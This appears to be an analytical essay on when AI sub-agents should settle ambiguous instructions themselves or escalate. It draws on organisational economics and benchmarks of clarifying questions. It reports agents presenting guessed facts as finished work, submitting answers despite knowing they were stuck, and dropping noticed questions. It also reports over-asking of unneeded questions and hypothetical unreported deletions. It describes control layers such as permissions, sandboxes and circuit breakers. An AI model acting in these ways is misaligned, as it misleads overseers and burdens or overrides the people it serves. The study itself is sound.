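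Even if every message were passed down perfectly, the agents wouldn't know what the manager wanted if she never said it. An agent can't tell from the customer table whether the shop should keep people who browse every week and never buy. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a human define success when a task is largely a matter of taste, such as designing a logo.

Sometimes the manager has no answer yet, perhaps because she hasn't thought about the browsers at all. Then there is no intended reading for an agent to guess, and the 0.8 in the earlier calculation doesn't refer to anything. Asking her makes her decide, while an agent that predicts her answer, even if it predicts well, takes away her chance to think about the question.

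The manager also has to answer for the result if a customer complains or an auditor asks for a missing record. Tomašev and colleagues note that delegation among people normally ties authority to responsibility. They warn that without some equivalent for AI, responsibility can spread so widely that nobody can tell who is culpable. If a sub-agent decides that "clean up" means "delete" and doesn't tell the manager, she is responsible for a choice she didn't know about.

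Managers routinely answer for their employees' decisions, as defenders of lower-tier discretion can point out, but a manager usually has some idea of which decisions she has left to her employees. Her responsibility is therefore a reason to ask her about decisions she hasn't delegated, rather than stop at a coordinator that can only guess what she wants. It doesn't require her to settle every detail.

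### Does coordination need a centre?

Economists have asked whether decisions that must match really need one decision-maker. Dessein's comparison of delegation with advice involved a single decision. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, study a firm with two divisions, each of which has its own decision, d, and its own local conditions, θ, that only its manager can see. The first division loses

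(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²

and the second division's loss has the same form. The first term is the loss from fitting local conditions badly. The second is the loss from a mismatch between the divisions, and δ sets how much matching matters. Each manager puts a weight λ on his own division's profit and 1 − λ on the other's, so λ = ½ means that he cares equally about both and λ = 1 that he cares only about his own.

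If the firm centralises, both managers report to a headquarters that wants the highest total profit and makes both decisions. If it decentralises, the managers tell each other about their conditions and each makes his own decision. Nobody can verify what a manager says.

Headquarters always matches the two decisions better, while the divisions always fit local conditions better. If λ is above ½ but below 17/28 (about 0.61), decentralisation does better however much matching matters. As δ rises, headquarters leans towards a compromise and responds less to each manager's report, so the managers exaggerate more and their reports become less informative. Communication between the two managers, by contrast, becomes more informative, because each wants to avoid a clash and so pays more attention to what the other tells him, which leaves less reason to exaggerate. Headquarters does better only when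 δ and λ are both large.

The formulas of Alonso and colleagues also give the size of the difference. Each loss below is the amount beyond what a fully informed headquarters would lose, with the combined variance of the two divisions' conditions set to 1.

| Importance of matching (δ) | Weight on own division (λ) | Extra loss if headquarters decides | Extra loss if the divisions decide |
|---|---|---|---|
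| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.063 | 0.072 |

When aims are close, as in the second row, the two structures perform almost equally well. At λ = ½ they tie exactly, because everyone reports truthfully.

Sub-agents that work on one job for one manager ought to have similar aims, so decentralisation would work better than centralisation or at least do little harm. They could still favour their own part of the job if developers train or assess them only on that part. General Motors had this problem before 1918, when it paid division managers a share of their own division's profits. It later tied bonuses to the whole corporation's results as well, and set up committees where divisions could exchange information.

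Other features of the model make it less reassuring for AI agents. Its divisions communicate well except that they exaggerate on purpose, whereas the agents that Khatua and colleagues tested communicated badly for non-strategic reasons. If one division decides first, it chooses what suits itself, knowing that the other will have to adjust. Deciding at headquarters is then better at any λ above ½, once matching matters enough. The shop's clean-up has this order, since the selection sub-agent chooses the accounts before anyone removes them or writes to customers. Most importantly, everyone in the model knows what counts as profit, and only the facts are scattered among subordinates. We therefore can't use it to work out who should decide when it's unclear what the principal wants.

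### The age of central information

A centre also needs time to assemble its wider view. In *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026) ask when that delay outweighs the benefit, assuming the agents share one objective. In their simplest example, two sensors give independent readings, each with variance σ². The task is to estimate the current average of the two, using either one sensor's current reading or both sensors' readings from τ seconds ago.

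With one fresh reading, the estimate misses the other sensor's half of the average, and the mean squared error is σ²/4. With both old readings, it misses only what has changed since, and the error is

(σ²/2)(1 − e^(−2τ/T)),

where T, the coherence time, measures how slowly the readings change. The two errors are equal when τ is about 0.35T. If T is an hour, one fresh reading beats a complete picture that is more than 21 minutes old.

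The interdependence that makes separate guesses dangerous in the shop also makes it reasonable to wait longer for a coordinator. Moeller and Krishnamachari also model many agents that draw on a shared resource, with a penalty of strength γ on their combined use and a penalty of strength q on each agent's own action. In this model, acting on fresh local information is better once the delay exceeds ½ ln(1 + γ/q) coherence times. If γ is zero, local information is better at any delay. When γ equals q, the threshold is again about 0.35T, and when γ is ten times q, it is about 1.2T.

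These thresholds apply when an agent must choose between a fresh local view and an old global one. A sub-agent that escalates can attach its latest reading to the question, and a coordinator can send down its overview for use alongside fresh local data. Moeller and Krishnamachari point out that extra information cannot make an agent's best decision worse, since the agent can ignore it.

Delay also matters much less for some questions than for others. A customer may place an order while the removal sub-agent waits for a reply, so the sub-agent should check the table again before it deletes anything. But the manager will probably still mean the same thing by "clean up" when she comes out of her meeting.

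## The case for limited discretion: decide some questions, escalate the rest

The argument for each extreme is strongest on certain questions. A sub-agent reading the customer table can find out which customers still buy, but only the manager knows whether she wants to keep the ones who don't. Advocates of limited discretion accept both points. They think an agent should settle an ambiguity itself when it is probably right and a mistake would do little harm, and should ask when a mistake is more likely or would do more harm.

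### When a question is worth asking

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) turns this into a formula. An agent has chosen an answer that has probability p of being right. If it escalates, a person spends time and effort worth c_l. If it acts and is wrong, the mistake does harm worth c_w, which is more than c_l. Acting correctly does no harm.

The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p)c_w, and the cost of asking is always c_l. Asking is cheaper when (1 − p)c_w is greater than c_l, which rearranges to

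p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side is the *escalation threshold*. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the manager doesn't have to express them in money.

Suppose, for illustration, that asking the shop's manager a question carries a loss of 1, wrongly archiving the accounts a loss of 4, and wrongly deleting them a loss of 200. The confidence threshold for acting without asking is then 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 for archiving and 1 − 1/200 = 0.995 for deleting. A sub-agent that is 90% sure it has understood the manager should archive without asking, because its expected loss is 0.4, less than the loss of 1 from asking. It should ask before deleting, because its expected loss there is 20.

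When stakes vary, the rule does better than never asking or always asking. Suppose a sub-agent faces 100 questions, 90 like the archive and 10 like the deletion, and is right 90% of the time on each kind. If it never asks, its expected loss is 236, mostly from the deletions. The loss falls to 100 if it always asks, and to 46 if it asks only about the deletions.

The formula assumes that whoever answers is always right. If the answer is right only with probability q, the agent should ask when p < q − c_l/c_w. It should therefore never ask someone who is no more likely than itself to be right.

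One answer may also settle many later questions. If the sub-agent would otherwise apply the same guess to ten similar clean-ups, the total loss from a wrong guess is 40, and the confidence it needs to archive without asking rises to 1 − 1/40 = 0.975. The agent that is 90% sure should now ask before archiving too. A sub-agent that considers each question separately will therefore ask too seldom about recurring matters.

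### Adding a coordinator

With three tiers, the agent has to choose whom to ask as well as whether to ask. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the sub-agent is right 90% of the time, the coordinator is right 96% of the time, and the manager is always right. Deciding alone carries no extra penalty, while each question carries a penalty of 0.2 if it goes to the coordinator and 1 if it goes to the manager. If an error carries a penalty of c, the expected penalty is 0.1c when the sub-agent decides, 0.2 + 0.04c when the coordinator decides, and 1 when the manager decides.

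The sub-agent and the coordinator do equally well when 0.06c = 0.2, which gives an error cost c of about 3.3. The coordinator and the manager do equally well when 0.04c = 0.8, which gives an error cost of 20. The sub-agent should therefore decide questions with an error cost below 3.3, the coordinator those between 3.3 and 20, and the manager those above 20.

| Cost of an error | Sub-agent decides | Coordinator decides | Manager decides | Cheapest |
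|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1 | Sub-agent |
| 4 (wrong archive) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1 | Coordinator |
| 15 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 1 | Coordinator |
| 50 | 5.00 | 2.20 | 1 | Manager |
| 200 (wrong deletion) | 20.00 | 8.20 | 1 | Manager |

When the sub-agent could ask only the manager, its best choice was to archive on its own judgement, but with the coordinator added as a middle tier, it should ask the coordinator. The benefit is only 0.04, so a short delay could cancel it.

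A coordinator is worth asking only if it has noticeably more information than the sub-agent. At these costs, a coordinator that is right less than 92% of the time is never the cheapest tier, whatever an error costs. A coordinator with only the manager's words "clean up" to go on may well be right less often than that.

How the coordinator reaches 96% also matters. Suppose it finds the manager's answer in her earlier messages for 60% of the questions and guesses the rest with 90% accuracy, which averages 96%. If it instead answers only the questions it has looked up and passes the others to the manager, a question about deletion costs 0.2, plus another 1 in the 40% of cases that reach her. The average is 0.6, compared with 1 for going straight to the manager. The coordinator is then worth asking first even when the stakes are high, as long as it doesn't present guesses as answers it has found.

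### Management by exception

In many firms, staff deal with routine matters and pass unusual ones up one tier at a time, an arrangement known as *management by exception*. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explains why this can be efficient. Matching a problem with someone who knows how to solve it takes effort, so it makes sense for production workers to learn the most common or easiest problems and for specialists to handle the harder or more exceptional ones. The specialists then spend little time on problems others could have solved.

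If each tier in the shop could answer 80% of the questions that reached it, the sub-agents would settle 800 of every 1,000 questions and the coordinator would settle 160, leaving 40 for the manager. Without the coordinator, she would see 200.

*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reviews the research that followed and reports that early empirical work had so far confirmed many of the theory's main implications. That work is about human organisations, so the theory needs some adjustment for AI agents. Human specialists know more because learning takes time and nobody can learn everything. A coordinator running on the same model as its sub-agent can add something only if it has seen more of the job, such as the manager's messages or the other agents' reports.

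How common a question is also doesn't show who can answer it. "What counts as inactive?" may come up in every clean-up, but the first time, the manager may be the only one who knows the answer. Garicano's reasoning suggests writing the manager's answer into the shop's policy so that later sub-agents can settle the question themselves.

A worker is also less likely to notice that he has misread an instruction than that he can't do a task. A mechanic who can't repair a machine usually finds out because the machine still doesn't run, whereas a sub-agent that misreads "clean up" finishes the work with no sign that it should have asked.

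### Delegation within limits

The threshold requires an agent to estimate its chance of being right on every question. A manager can remove the need for these estimates by deciding beforehand which choices she will allow. In 1977 the economist Bengt Holmström posed the problem of which choices a manager should allow when the agent knows more than she does and wants something slightly different.

*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) covers the case where the principal can't commit to payments that depend on what the agent does. This case fits AI agents, since they receive no pay. When the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's, the principal does best to let the agent choose anything between two limits.

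The model Dessein used to compare delegation with advice shows where to set the cap. In that model, the right share of dormant accounts to remove is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the sub-agent wants to overshoot it by b. Ball and Gao (2023) explain in *Benefiting from Bias* that the manager should set the cap at the share they would choose if they knew only that the right share was high enough for the cap to bind.

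If the cap binds from some value t upwards, the sub-agent prefers t + b when the right value is t. The average right value above t is (1 + t)/2. Setting the two equal gives t = 1 − 2b and a cap of 1 − b. With b = 0.1, the sub-agent may remove up to 90% of the accounts. It overshoots by 0.1 when the right value is below 0.8 and stops at 0.9 when the right value is higher. The manager's expected loss falls from b² to b² − (4/3)b³.

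| Bias (b) | Best cap | Loss without a cap | Loss with the cap | Loss if the manager decides without information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |

The cap hardly matters when the agent's bias is small. At a bias of 0.3, though, capped delegation is about a third better than letting the manager decide in ignorance, and unlimited delegation is worse. The best cap gets lower as the agent's bias grows.

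A sub-agent in this model never consults its manager. If it wants to remove 95% of the accounts, it removes only the 90% that the cap allows. Limited discretion adds the option of escalating such a case to the manager. With b = 0.1, her average loss in cases where the cap restricts the sub-agent is only about 0.003. Even if she could always find the right value, she should look into these cases only if the effort involved amounts to a smaller loss than that.

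The manager may also not know how biased an agent is. Armstrong's *Delegation and Discretion* (1995) shows that she should offer less discretion when the agent is more likely to be untrustworthy. Trustworthy agents then can't do some things she would have liked them to do. A shop that tries out a new model under tight limits accepts the same drawback, since the model may be good at the work it isn't allowed to do.

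Malenko's *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* describes two common ways companies limit a division manager's discretion. Upper management lets the manager approve projects below a certain size and decides on larger ones itself. It also gives her a spending account, so whatever she spends on one project reduces what is left for the next.

An AI agent needs a limit on each action and a limit on the total. If the shop allowed its sub-agent to delete up to 50 accounts at a time without asking, the agent could delete all 4,000 dormant accounts in 80 batches without ever exceeding the limit. It could do this without intending to evade the rule, because programs ordinarily process long lists in batches. A limit on the total would stop it at the number the manager chose.

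The best set of permitted choices is sometimes an interval with a gap in it. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent has to work to learn the facts. If its bias is small enough, the principal should forbid the choices around the one it would make without investigating, which gives it more reason to investigate. In the shop, a sub-agent that may always archive everything has no need to find out which customers still buy. But this argument assumes that investigating is a burden to the agent, which is doubtful for a language model.

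### Reversible and checkable work

In their framework for delegation, Tomašev and colleagues describe features of a task, including reversibility, that a developer can use to set limits without estimating probabilities. They want stricter controls on sending an email than on drafting it, and on deleting a database than on flagging an entry in it, because sending and deleting are irreversible.

They apply the same idea to permissions. An agent can hold standing permissions for routine work that is reversible and not critical. For high-stakes work, it should get access only when it needs it and only until the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate. The shop's removal sub-agent could then always archive, but it could delete only after the manager approved a particular list, and it would lose that permission once the list was done.

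Being able to reverse a mistake reduces its harm only if someone notices in time. Suppose a wrong archive does 2 units of harm if the manager spots it at once and 10 if customers discover it first. If the sub-agent flags its assumption and the manager then spots 75% of mistakes, the average harm of a wrong archive is 4 units, and the confidence threshold for archiving without asking stays at 0.75. If the sub-agent says nothing and she spots only 25%, the average harm is 8 units and the threshold rises to 0.875. A sub-agent that is 80% sure may then archive if it reports its assumption, but should ask if it isn't going to.

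The framework's second feature is verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a coordinator hands over a task only once there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the coordinator keeps dividing the task until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test.

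Contract-first decomposition is more useful for finding questions about intent than for answering them. A coordinator that tries to write a test for "clean up inactive accounts" has to specify which accounts are inactive and what should have happened to them, so it can notice both ambiguities before anyone acts on the request. But the test will reflect the coordinator's interpretation. If it guesses that "inactive" means no login for a year, a sub-agent that removes exactly those accounts passes, even if the manager meant no purchases for a year. Dividing the task further doesn't help, because the smaller tasks contain no more information about what she wants.

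Tomašev and colleagues also set a lower bound, which they call a "complexity floor". When a task is short, its outcome is fairly certain and the stakes are low, negotiating and verifying can take more effort than the task is worth, so the agent should just do it. They give reasons for these limits, but their framework is a proposal and includes no measurements of how well the limits work.

### Authority that grows with a record

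Limits set on the first day will probably be wrong later, since the shop learns more about its agents as they work. Tomašev and colleagues propose "graduated authority", in which a little-trusted agent works under tight constraints, such as mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of each transaction, while one with a good reputation works with minimal intervention. If an agent's reputation suddenly falls, or a monitoring system flags suspicious behaviour, an automatic circuit breaker cancels its permissions all the way down the chain of delegation.

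A higher threshold requires a longer record. The threshold for archiving is 75%, and an agent that made the right choice only 75% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of getting 11 independent decisions right in a row. Eleven checked successes are therefore fairly good evidence that an agent meets that threshold. For deleting, where the threshold is 99.5%, the manager would need about 600 successes without a mistake to be as sure. A small shop might never make that many comparable decisions.

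The agent's record also has to cover the kind of decision it would be trusted to make. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Even if it doesn't, hundreds of correct decisions to archive something are little evidence that it knows when the manager wants something deleted. And if nobody checks how the agent interpreted its instructions, unnoticed mistakes will be recorded as successes.

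Dixon's study of delegation in organisations builds the adjustment into a formula. The organisation follows a weighted average of recommendations from the AI and from an independently validated process, and it changes the AI's weight as evidence about its reliability comes in. Dixon separates this evidence from the AI's reported confidence, which should not by itself give it authority.

Dixon simulated the adaptive policy and five simpler ones. The adaptive policy scored highest when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When quality stayed poor, a simpler rule that moved straight back towards the validated process did better. The scores measure how well each policy met an objective Dixon defined, so they depend partly on that choice. Averaging also works better for a sum of money than for an ambiguity, because the shop can't partly delete an account. But it could let a sub-agent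 delete a small batch of accounts and wait for complaints before continuing.

### How developers write the rule

The "scope of autonomy" in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec resembles Holmström's solution because it fixes the agent's limits in advance. The Model Spec also requires the agent to pause for clarification, which adds the escalation that Holmström's model lacks. For old promotional emails, it advises the agent to propose archiving them. Archiving makes a mistake less harmful, and checking with the user makes one less likely.

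Anthropic's constitution treats a Claude coordinator's reply to its sub-agents as an instruction, so sub-agents would naturally send it their questions. In the three-tier example, asking the coordinator works well when the loss from an error is between 3.3 and 20. Above 20, the coordinator has to recognise that it should not answer from its own judgement.

Developers can also enforce some limits in software. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), whose product claims Soldani checked against Anthropic's documentation, distinguishes four layers of control in Claude Code. Written instructions are only advisory, while permission rules, a sandbox that restricts what the agent can reach, and isolation by the operating system are enforced. Soldani considers confusing these layers the most common cause of losing control of an agent. If the shop writes "ask before deleting" in the project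 file that Claude reads, the agent may still delete something without asking, but a permission rule that blocks deletion prevents it from using that command however confident it is.

Soldani notes that when a scheduled task runs in Claude Code's auto mode, an automated classifier may approve the agent's actions without passing the question to a person. The classifier might recognise that deleting 4,000 records is dangerous, but it has no more information than the agent about what the manager meant.

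Soldani also recommends that every instruction to an agent contain an outcome, context, boundaries and evidence. For the removal sub-agent, the outcome could be that the accounts on the list no longer appear in the shop's active records, and the context would mention the audit. The boundaries would rule out permanent deletion, which removes the ambiguity where a wrong guess would do the most harm. The evidence would be a count of archived accounts and a test that restores one of them.

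### Costs and probabilities nobody knows

The obvious objection to the threshold is that no one knows the costs needed to set it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they treat the cost of an error and the cost of a person's review as known and fixed, though in practice both may be uncertain or depend on the context. For example, the fortieth question of the day probably burdens a manager more than the first.

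But rough numbers are often good enough. An agent that is 90% sure should ask whenever a mistake would be more than ten times as bad as asking a question. In the shop, the ratio is 4 for archiving and 200 for deleting, so the agent should archive without asking but ask before deleting. A wrong archive could be more than twice as bad as estimated, and a wrong deletion only a tenth as bad, without changing either decision. Precise numbers matter only when the ratio is close to the threshold, where choosing wrongly between asking and acting does little harm on average.

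Deciding what counts as one question is harder. The cost of 200 was for deleting the whole list. Divided equally among 4,000 accounts, it is 0.05 per account, less than the cost of asking. A sub-agent that considered the accounts one at a time would decide each time not to ask the manager, and would delete them all based on one unconfirmed reading. The calculation has to cover everything that depends on the same reading, but the sub-agent may see only part of that.

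An agent can also misjudge its chance of being right. If it overestimates by five percentage points, it acts as though the threshold were five points lower. For archiving, this does little harm. The agent will sometimes act when it is only 70% likely to be right, at an expected loss of 1.2, compared with 1 for asking. For deleting, it will sometimes act when it is 95% likely to be right, at an expected loss of 10. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected loss rises as the overestimate or underestimate grows, and they found in experiments that models differ widely in how sure they need to be before they act.

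The threshold is therefore hardest to use where it matters most, because no one can expect a language model to distinguish a 99% chance from a 99.5% chance. For deletions, the manager would do better to have the agent ask every time unless a written policy already gives the answer. When the agent would have been right, this wastes at most one question. Where mistakes do little harm, she can leave more to the agent's estimate. The agent should also ask her about questions she hasn't yet made up her mind on, if the choice matters to her.

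### Who judges whether a question falls within the limits

Even a flat rule leaves the agent something to interpret. Suppose the manager tells the removal sub-agent that it may archive accounts but must ask before deleting any, and the shop's software permanently erases archived accounts after thirty days. Archiving an account therefore deletes it a month later. The agent has to decide on its own whether the rule covers archiving, before anyone else knows there is a question. A second rule defining deletion would need interpreting too.

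Advocates of limited discretion have two replies. The agent can treat its doubt about the rule like any other ambiguity and ask whenever it isn't sure enough that the action is within its limits. The developer can also enforce a permission so that the agent doesn't have to make the judgement. A rule that blocks the archive command until someone approves it works even if the sub-agent doesn't know about the thirty days.

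The first reply works only if the agent is in doubt. The second covers only actions that the agent takes through its tools and that the developer foresaw. The selection sub-agent, which only reads the customer table, breaks no rule whichever meaning of "inactive" it picks, and it will ask about the word only if it notices that the word has another meaning.

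## Can agents tell which questions they should not settle?

Limited discretion works only if an agent recognizes which questions fall outside it. Researchers test this by withholding information a task needs, giving the agent a way to ask for it, and recording what the agent asks.

### Gaps that appear during the work

Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built HiL-Bench, a benchmark of 300 tasks that usually have three to five deliberate gaps in the information each. Many of these gaps appear only after the agent starts work. The agent can question a simulated colleague, a second language model that has a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets a gap, this model gives the missing fact, and otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

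Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching the task's materials or following common practice. They kept only tasks that models almost never completed without asking, but that at least one model could usually complete when given all the missing facts. So when an agent has the asking tool and still fails a task, it has usually failed to ask.

| Tasks and model | Completed with full information | Completed when it had to decide whether to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that hit a gap | Ask-F1 |
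|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Programming: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Programming: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Programming: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |

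A task counted as completed if at least one of the model's three attempts succeeded. The paper's prose and overview figure give slightly different values for some of these results, but both show a steep fall.

Part of the fall comes from the scoring, because an agent has to resolve every gap to complete a task. The database tasks have four gaps on average, and Opus asked about 61% of the gaps overall. If it caught each gap independently, it would ask about all four in only about 14% of attempts. Similarly, in the shop's clean-up, failing to ask about "inactive" can spoil the job even if the agent asks about everything else.

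An agent could close every gap by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also score the questions. *Recall* is the share of gaps the agent asked about, and *precision* is the share of its questions that hit a gap. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is low if either of them is low. Suppose the clean-up has four gaps and an agent asks five questions, three of which each hit a different gap. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 75%, and its Ask-F1 is about 67%. An agent that needs 50 questions to close four gaps out of five has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so it scores 14.5%.

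Ask-F1 does not measure how serious a mistake is. An agent that asks only two questions, each about a real gap, and misses the other three gaps scores 57%, higher than the agent that asked 50 questions. But if each question carries a penalty of 1 and each missed gap leads to a wrong deletion with a penalty of 200, the agent that asked 50 questions totals 250 and the other totals 602. If each missed gap leads instead to a wrong archive, with a penalty of 4, the totals are 54 and 14. A shop that wanted an agent for deletions could therefore pick the worse one if it relied on the score.

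The benchmark also leaves out questions that an agent may reasonably settle itself, because the reviewers removed gaps that had a sensible default. It therefore measures how often agents miss questions they should always ask, but provides little evidence of how well they distinguish those questions from ones they can settle.

Newer models do better. GPT-5.5 completed 32% of the programming tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. Across both kinds of task, GPT-5.5 completed 29%, Claude Opus 4.7 27%, and Opus 4.6 24%. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do. But GPT-5.5 asked about only 53% of the gaps.

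### Noticing a question and then dropping it

An agent may miss a gap, or notice it and carry on anyway. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts and found that the GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. Letting these models ask questions changed little, because they rarely noticed anything to ask about.

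Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. On the database tasks, with the asking tool available, it did this in 40% of the failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or invented something. There were only 20 such failures, so the percentage is rough.

A later model, Claude Opus 4.8, also dropped questions it had noticed. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, gave it vague database requests and let it search the database and question a simulated user. In their main set of 171 tasks, each request had 3.6 known ambiguities on average. When they told the agent to list its questions before asking any, it planned 4.1 and asked 3.3. After a few answers, or after finding something in the database, it became confident enough to write its query. It stopped mentioning the remaining questions without ever judging them irrelevant.

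When Li and colleagues gave the agent all the information about the database at the start, it asked fewer questions than an agent that had to look things up (2.0 per task against 2.3) and got fewer answers right (70% against 74%). A sub-agent that searches the shop's policies before asking might likewise find enough to stop it from asking, but not enough to answer correctly.

Forcing the agent to ask more questions raised its accuracy from 65% when it had to ask two to 89% when it had to ask ten. With ten, though, it wasted an average of 2.9 questions on points that weren't critical and 1.8 on points the user couldn't clarify.

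Li and colleagues got better results by keeping the agent's list of questions outside the text it generates. Their system, PlanPool, lets the agent add questions as it works, but blocks the final answer until the agent has asked or explicitly dropped every question on the list.

| Method | Ambiguities it asked about | Wrong answers with an ambiguity left open | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
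| Agent decides freely | 74% | 17.0% | 2.3 |
| Agent lists its questions first | 81% | 10.5% | 3.3 |
| PlanPool | 88% | 8.2% | 4.2 |

The gain in accuracy was less reliable. On a second set of 225 tasks, PlanPool and the agent that decided freely both got 67% of answers right, although fewer of PlanPool's right answers relied on unchecked assumptions.

A coordinator could keep a list like this for its sub-agents and refuse a report from the removal sub-agent until someone had answered "archive or delete?" or struck it out. That would stop agents from forgetting questions on the list, but it wouldn't catch questions that no agent thought to write down.

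The agent that decided freely whether to ask left at least one ambiguity open in 57% of the 171 tasks, and about 70% of its answers to those tasks were still right. Under the threshold rule, an agent that is right 70% of the time should ask only if a mistake is more than about three times as bad as a question. But the average is of little use to an agent that can't tell which of its guesses are wrong.

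### Too many questions and too few

A test can show whether an agent leaves harmless gaps in a task alone only if some of the gaps are harmless. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from existing tasks and ran agents on the altered versions to see whether the loss mattered. Of the 285 altered tasks, the agents failed 121 every time, had mixed results on 94, and reliably worked out what was missing in the other 70.

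The table gives the share of attempts in which each model asked at least one question.

| Model | Using online tools | Office work | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

On programming tasks, being able to ask questions raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 79% of the time whether or not it could ask. But an agent can evidently ask unnecessary questions and still miss necessary ones. A language model that reviewed the attempts containing questions found that GPT-5.2 had asked unnecessary ones in 38% of them and left out necessary ones in 21%, compared with 8% and 31% for Gemini 3 Flash.

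A model's habits in one test may not carry over to another. GPT-5.2 asked more readily than any other model in Pu and colleagues' test, while two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, asked the fewest questions in the main HiL-Bench comparison. The difference may lie in the models, but the tests also left out information in different ways. Pu and colleagues removed words from the request, which a careful reader can spot at once, whereas many of HiL-Bench's gaps appear only during the work. The shop would have to test a model on clean-ups like its own to learn how often the model asks.

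Vague wording seems to mislead agents more than missing wording. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption. Deleting the detail could lead agents to notice that something was missing. The manager's terms "inactive" and "clean up" are vague in the same way as "the file".

Agents respond to what they are told about the user's availability. Over 300 attempts at the online-tool tasks, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions said that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when they said that the user was very busy. The benefit of asking also fell, from 25.6 to 16.7 points on a measure of partial progress. One sentence in a prompt can therefore change an agent's escalation threshold substantially, even if the agent is given no numbers.

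*From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tests what happens when an instruction is already complete. An agent reads a written brief for a mechanical part and turns it into a precise problem, which engineering software solves by working out where the part needs material. Of the 50 briefs, 40 stated everything the agent needed, seven left out a necessary fact, and three described something impossible, which the agent should refuse.

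OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol handled 44 of 50 briefs correctly when it had to assume any missing facts. It delivered the other six as finished work, although it had guessed a missing fact in five and added supports that nobody had requested in the sixth. When the researchers let it ask questions, it handled all 50 correctly.

It asked 59 questions to do so, 45 of them about briefs that already stated everything. On those briefs, asking was associated with only one corrected error. Yang and Wang did not check how many of the 45 questions the briefs could have answered, so some may have been reasonable. An engineer would probably still find most of them tiresome.

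The researchers also tried a narrower rule, under which the agent labelled each value as stated or assumed and could ask only about the assumed ones. It asked six questions, none about complete briefs, and got 47 briefs right. When the agent could ask about anything, it asked 53 more questions and made three fewer errors, or about 18 extra questions per error prevented. By the shop's illustrative figures, a mistake is 4 times as bad as a question in archiving and 200 times as bad in deletion, so the narrower rule suits archiving and the freer one suits deletion.

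Given the same freedom to ask, Claude Opus 5.5 asked seven questions and made four errors. Two errors were guesses about a missing load, and a question could have prevented them. In the other two it mixed up units, and it had no reason to ask because nothing was missing from the brief. The difference in accuracy between the two models was small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in the number of questions was large.

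These results are useful because the models are among the newest in any of the tests, but the test conditions favored the agent. Yang and Wang wrote the briefs and judged the outcomes themselves. A program that held the right answers replied to the agent's questions, and it supplied the missing fact even when none of the agent's suggested options was correct. Yang and Wang describe the perfect score as an upper bound.

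### Does a model know how likely it is to be right?

An agent that notices a question still has to judge whether its answer is good enough. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models and five datasets of real human decisions. Each model made a prediction, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan, and then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

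The researchers told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind, and varied the figure. They used the model's choices to estimate its *implicit threshold*, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for two models. By the fitted trend, those two would escalate more than half the time even at 100% accuracy.

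A threshold of 53% fits someone who thinks a mistake is about twice as bad as a question. GPT-5-nano's threshold was 91%, which fits a mistake about 11 times as bad. Nobody had told either model how to weigh mistakes against questions. The two models come from the same family, and neither family nor size predicted the threshold. If the shop swapped one model for another without changing its instructions, it might get far more or far fewer questions.

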